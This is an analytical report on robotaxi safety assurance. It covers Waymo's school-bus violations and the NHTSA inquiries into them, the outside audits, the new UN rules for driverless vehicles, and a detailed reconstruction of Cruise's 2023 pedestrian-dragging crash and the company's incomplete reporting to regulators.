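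Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, objected in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* that Waymo's total mileage is a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year. This objection is weak because the precision of the comparison depends on how many crashes Waymo's cars have had and how large the difference is, not on their share of national traffic. The objection would have more force against a claim about deaths.

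### The school-bus violations

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, began investigating after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving round such a bus. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

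A software fault could make a Waymo car pass a school bus after slowing down or stopping, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025 and filed a formal recall on 10 December. Wilson (2026) says in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that the recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

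On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. The agency's filing, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), says that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The inquiry is not a finding against the company.

That majority shows that the fault survived the fix, but it does not prove that the fix was useless. It covers a longer period, in which Waymo was also expanding, and NHTSA has not released the total, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because a citation requires a police officer or camera to record the violation, and schools close for the summer.

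The episode shows that a car can have an excellent crash record and still drive in a way that could eventually kill a child. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*, so the violations did not affect the comparison with human drivers. Waymo's criteria on traffic law, vulnerable road users and high-severity situations should have caught the fault before release, and field monitoring should have caught it afterwards.

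Waymo has not explained which of these failed. Its tests may have checked whether the car stopped for the bus but not whether it stayed stopped, a gap like the one in SMIRK's braking tests. Or the reviewers may have seen a weak result and judged it acceptable alongside the good ones, as the process allows.

Waymo could have tested the fix on the road fairly quickly. By the rule of three, about 3,000 encounters without a failure would show that its cars fail at fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000. If 200 cars each met one bus per school day, the test would take three school weeks. The Board could have kept driverless cars away from school routes at the start and end of the school day until the results were available.

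Teoh and colleagues note that federal investigators are also examining a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board opened that investigation in 2026. One minor collision is weak evidence about the overall crash rate, but the investigators may be able to establish whether the car was driving as cautiously as a school zone requires.

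### What the outside auditors examined

In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited two of its programmes, including the one for managing its safety case. The auditors read the programme's policies, including those on writing claims and choosing evidence, and interviewed employees to check that staff followed them. TÜV SÜD found that the programme met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases, and an industry group's guidance on assessing such cases.

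The other was remote assistance, in which a car in an unusual situation requests information from a person but keeps control of its own driving. The auditors spent several days on site looking at training and practice.

Both audits covered processes. Waymo does not say in its announcement that the auditors judged whether its targets were strict enough, reran simulations or tested how the cars behave near school buses. The first audit is good evidence that the safety case is more than publicity but, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it is only indirect evidence that the product is safe.

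Waymo does not list UL 4600 among the standards the auditors used. This American standard, now in its third edition (2023), is specifically about safety cases for autonomous products. It lists subjects that the case should cover, such as sensors, maintenance, interactions with people and faults found in service, and it calls for independent assessment. Its long lists help counter the tendency to argue only from favourable evidence. But it sets no maximum crash rate, so two companies could conform to it with very different levels of risk. Favarò and colleagues cite UL 4600 as one of the standards that shaped their thinking, but they do not claim that Waymo conforms to it.

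### United Nations rules for driverless vehicles

Governments have now made the safety case the basis for international rules. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The forum adopted two sets of rules, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation, because countries belong to different treaties on vehicle standards.

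According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires a manufacturer to have a safety management system, to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and to document a safety case for the whole driving task. The manufacturer must then monitor its vehicles in service and report problems. Draft guidance also covers how manufacturers should show that their simulators are credible. Waymo's process already includes most of this.

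Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This suits a technology for which nobody can write a complete list of tests, but it relies heavily on the judgment of the authority that reads the safety case. An assessor would need access to the targets that Waymo keeps private, and enough expertise to question them. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning that will need refinement, not a definitive validation of the technology.

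The technical regulation will not become American law unless NHTSA writes it into US rules. Until then, Waymo's own Safety Board will continue to decide when its software is ready.

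## What failed at Cruise after the San Francisco collision of October 2023

In 2023 Waymo's main rival in San Francisco was Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM). On 2 October, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car, which ran her over and stopped. It then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

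Much of what outsiders know comes from two investigations that Cruise paid for and released (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what staff knew and what they told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Cruise blacked out large parts of Exponent's analysis as confidential. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the two accounts into one timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

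### The collision, second by second

The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. Times in the table are in seconds from when the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | What happened | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk and starts across the Cruise car's lane | 5.5 mph |
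| −5.3 | She leaves that lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in front of the Nissan because of oncoming traffic | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her, and a front wheel then runs over her | 18.6 mph |
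| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, with a rear wheel on her legs | 0 |

The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths crossed almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her. But it checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path, not whether they would hit each other.

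Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her, but Exponent's own figures suggest otherwise. Exponent calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact, and the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that point. At the speed it was travelling, the Cruise car needed about 1.2 seconds to stop. If it had started braking within half a second of the Nissan's collision, it would have stopped before she landed, nearly 50 feet short of her.

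A human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, because people typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard, judging the car sometimes as a machine with superior abilities and sometimes as an ordinary driver. He also criticises the car for more than doubling its speed while she crossed its lane, which left it less time to stop. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

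### Why the car moved again

After a crash, the software chose a response based partly on what the car had hit and which part of the car had hit it. It treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible person, so its failure to keep recognising the woman made no difference at this stage. The critical mistake was recording the frontal impact as a less serious side impact. This led the car to pull over out of traffic instead of making an emergency stop.

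The software used the woman's last tracked position to locate the impact. By then she was so close to the car that its laser sensors could detect only one raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car, although she was in front of it.

A second error was in Cruise's map. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over rule would have let it stay, but the map had mislabelled the lane's edge. With a correct map, the car might have stayed still despite the first error.

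The car moved off 0.05 seconds after stopping. It had requested help from a remote assistance centre in Arizona but did not wait for an answer. By the time an operator connected, within about five seconds, the car was already dragging the pedestrian. A side camera showed her lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them as part of a person.

A runtime monitor for mechanical and computer malfunctions finally stopped the car. The pedestrian's body made a wheel slip, and the monitor responded to the mismatch in wheel speeds. Without that response, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent found no broken sensor or software fault that could have contributed. The design itself was inadequate, which is the kind of hazard the car standard ISO 21448 covers.

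### A rare event or a gap in the analysis

Neither investigation covered Cruise's wider safety processes. Neither describes Cruise's hazard analysis or what the company's safety case claimed about the car moving after a crash, so it is unclear whether Cruise's engineers missed this hazard or identified it and accepted the risk. The rule shows that they expected the car to hit people occasionally and thought it acceptable for the car to pull over after some of those impacts.

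Staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", and Kyle Vogt, then chief executive, called it an "edge case". The sequence was unusual. A pedestrian stopped in traffic, a driver hit her without braking, she landed in the next lane, and the position of her leg misled the software. Cruise said this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. Few analysts would have listed that exact sequence in advance, and it would be impossible to list every similar one.

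An analyst could have identified the hazard without predicting the sequence of events, because hazard analysis can start from a dangerous situation, such as the car moving with someone underneath. A cyclist who fell in front of the car could end up underneath it even if no second vehicle were involved. Engineers can also ask what would happen if each function's output were wrong, as in the failure analysis that Rolls-Royce's first checklist required. For example, if the software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact, the car could drive over the person it had just hit.

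In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) says it is "quite foreseeable" that a collision will throw a pedestrian into another lane. He argues that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical analysis.

Cruise's recall notice supports him. It describes the defect as a car pulling over when it should stay still, and says this could happen after the car hit a pedestrian low on the ground. It does not say a second vehicle had to be involved. Within a month, Cruise had a software update that it said would have kept the car stationary, so the problem was not especially hard to fix.

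The danger of pulling over is easier to see in hindsight, and the maneuver did have a safety purpose, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. City officials had also complained for months about robotaxis blocking roads and emergency crews. Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced the pullover rule, but the investigations do not confirm it. Waiting a few seconds for a remote operator, however, would have caused little obstruction.

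Rarity reasonably explains the first impact, at least by the standard of a human driver, but it poorly explains the dragging, which a sound hazard analysis should have anticipated. If none of Cruise's cars had injured a pedestrian before, its record of five million miles contained no evidence of how they would behave after injuring one.

### What staff knew and what officials were told

People working for Cruise had signs of the dragging almost immediately. According to notes of later interviews, one remote operator saw the woman land on the bonnet and another saw the car pulling over. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood behind the car. But Cruise first classed the crash as minor, and nobody interviewed the remote operators until 10 October. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did.

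At 3:45 a.m. an engineer worked out from the car's data that it had dragged the pedestrian, and told colleagues in an online channel with 77 employees. The full video had been available since 2:14, but the system did not notify anyone until 6:28, when it had processed all the car's other data. Before the first meeting with officials that morning, more than 100 employees had been told about the dragging.

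Senior managers were preoccupied with news stories that blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan. They decided not to correct their public statement. Staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian, and showed them a video that ended before the car dragged her.

Cruise planned to play officials the full video and wait for questions. A senior lawyer considered the car's movement the "biggest issue", according to notes from the preparation for a call with the federal regulator, NHTSA. On the call, the video failed before it showed the movement, and nobody from Cruise described it. Several participants recalled someone remarking that a car should never move while a person is trapped under it, but nobody pointed out that the Cruise car had done so.

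The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says the video it saw that day ended at the first stop. Most of the Cruise staff present say they played the full video, with interruptions, and a forensic check could not determine which account was correct. City officials saw the full video without interruption that afternoon and asked about the car's movement after the first stop, which Cruise confirmed.

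NHTSA requires companies to report certain automated-driving crashes within one day, update the report on the tenth day and add important new information later. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024) quotes the instruction to describe "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". These reports are part of assurance because they show whether a car's safety measures worked on the road and whether its approval still makes sense. For that purpose, the car's movement after it first stopped was the most important fact about this crash.

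Cruise left the dragging of the pedestrian out of its first two reports to NHTSA. A paralegal drafted the first, and Koopman notes that the lawyer who had identified the "biggest issue" approved a draft that omitted it. For the second, the paralegal asked colleagues for any updates on the incident or the pedestrian. One replied that there were none, referring only to the pedestrian's medical condition, but the paralegal took this to mean there were no updates on the incident either. Cruise first reported the dragging to NHTSA in writing in November, after GM urged it to.

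Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and found no proof that staff meant to mislead regulators. It noted that NHTSA had received the full video the afternoon after the crash. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office.

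The admission deserves more weight than Quinn Emanuel's report, because the firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that the report omits GM's internal discussions. Still, Cruise sent NHTSA the video, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to hide the dragging completely. Some staff plausibly hoped officials would not ask about it. Second-hand accounts describe relief after the DMV meeting that the agency had not noticed.

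### Penalties and the end of the robotaxi business

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, effective immediately. Koopman thinks the agency acted mainly because it felt deceived. But the suspension order also cited the car's behaviour, so Cruise might have lost the permits even if it had given a full account on the first day. Cruise then paused driverless service everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles.

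Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The injured woman will reportedly receive a settlement of $8 million to $12 million.

The official penalties were smaller. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million. In the criminal case, Cruise paid a $500,000 fine and entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks its terms. Cruise had offered to pay $75,000 to California's utilities regulator, which also licenses robotaxi services. The regulator fined it $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

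NHTSA's other conditions were probably more useful for safety. Cruise had to report every 90 days on its software updates, known traffic violations and the measures it used to judge safety. It also had to disclose the limits for those measures, including any at which it would reduce its operations. Waymo does not publish its equivalent targets.

In December 2024 GM said it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The long suspension probably made Cruise less able to compete, but GM did not give the collision as a reason.

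### Records and powers that could have changed the outcome

Judging from the timeline, the most valuable record would have been a written safety requirement that, after hitting a possible person, the car must stay still until a remote operator confirms that nobody is underneath. This would almost certainly have prevented the dragging, though not the first impact. The operator would have needed a live view from the side camera and the power to keep the car stationary.

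A closed-course test with a dummy lying in front of the car might have revealed the software's error in locating the impact. Engineers would have had to vary the dummy's position, since a dummy with straight legs might not have triggered the error.

If Cruise had required remote operators to log what they saw and send it directly to a named investigator, it could have learned of the dragging within minutes instead of six hours. Quinn Emanuel recommends that a chief safety officer or senior engineer, together with a regulatory lawyer, approve every crash report. But one senior lawyer apparently knew about the dragging and still approved a draft that omitted it. A form with a separate question about whether the car had moved after its first stop would have made the omission much harder.

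The company also lacked a safety officer who could ground the fleet without the chief executive's consent. The day after the crash, engineers and safety staff asked whether to stop the cars until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the fleet's overall safety record. Grounding the cars would have protected other pedestrians from the same fault during the three weeks before the suspension.
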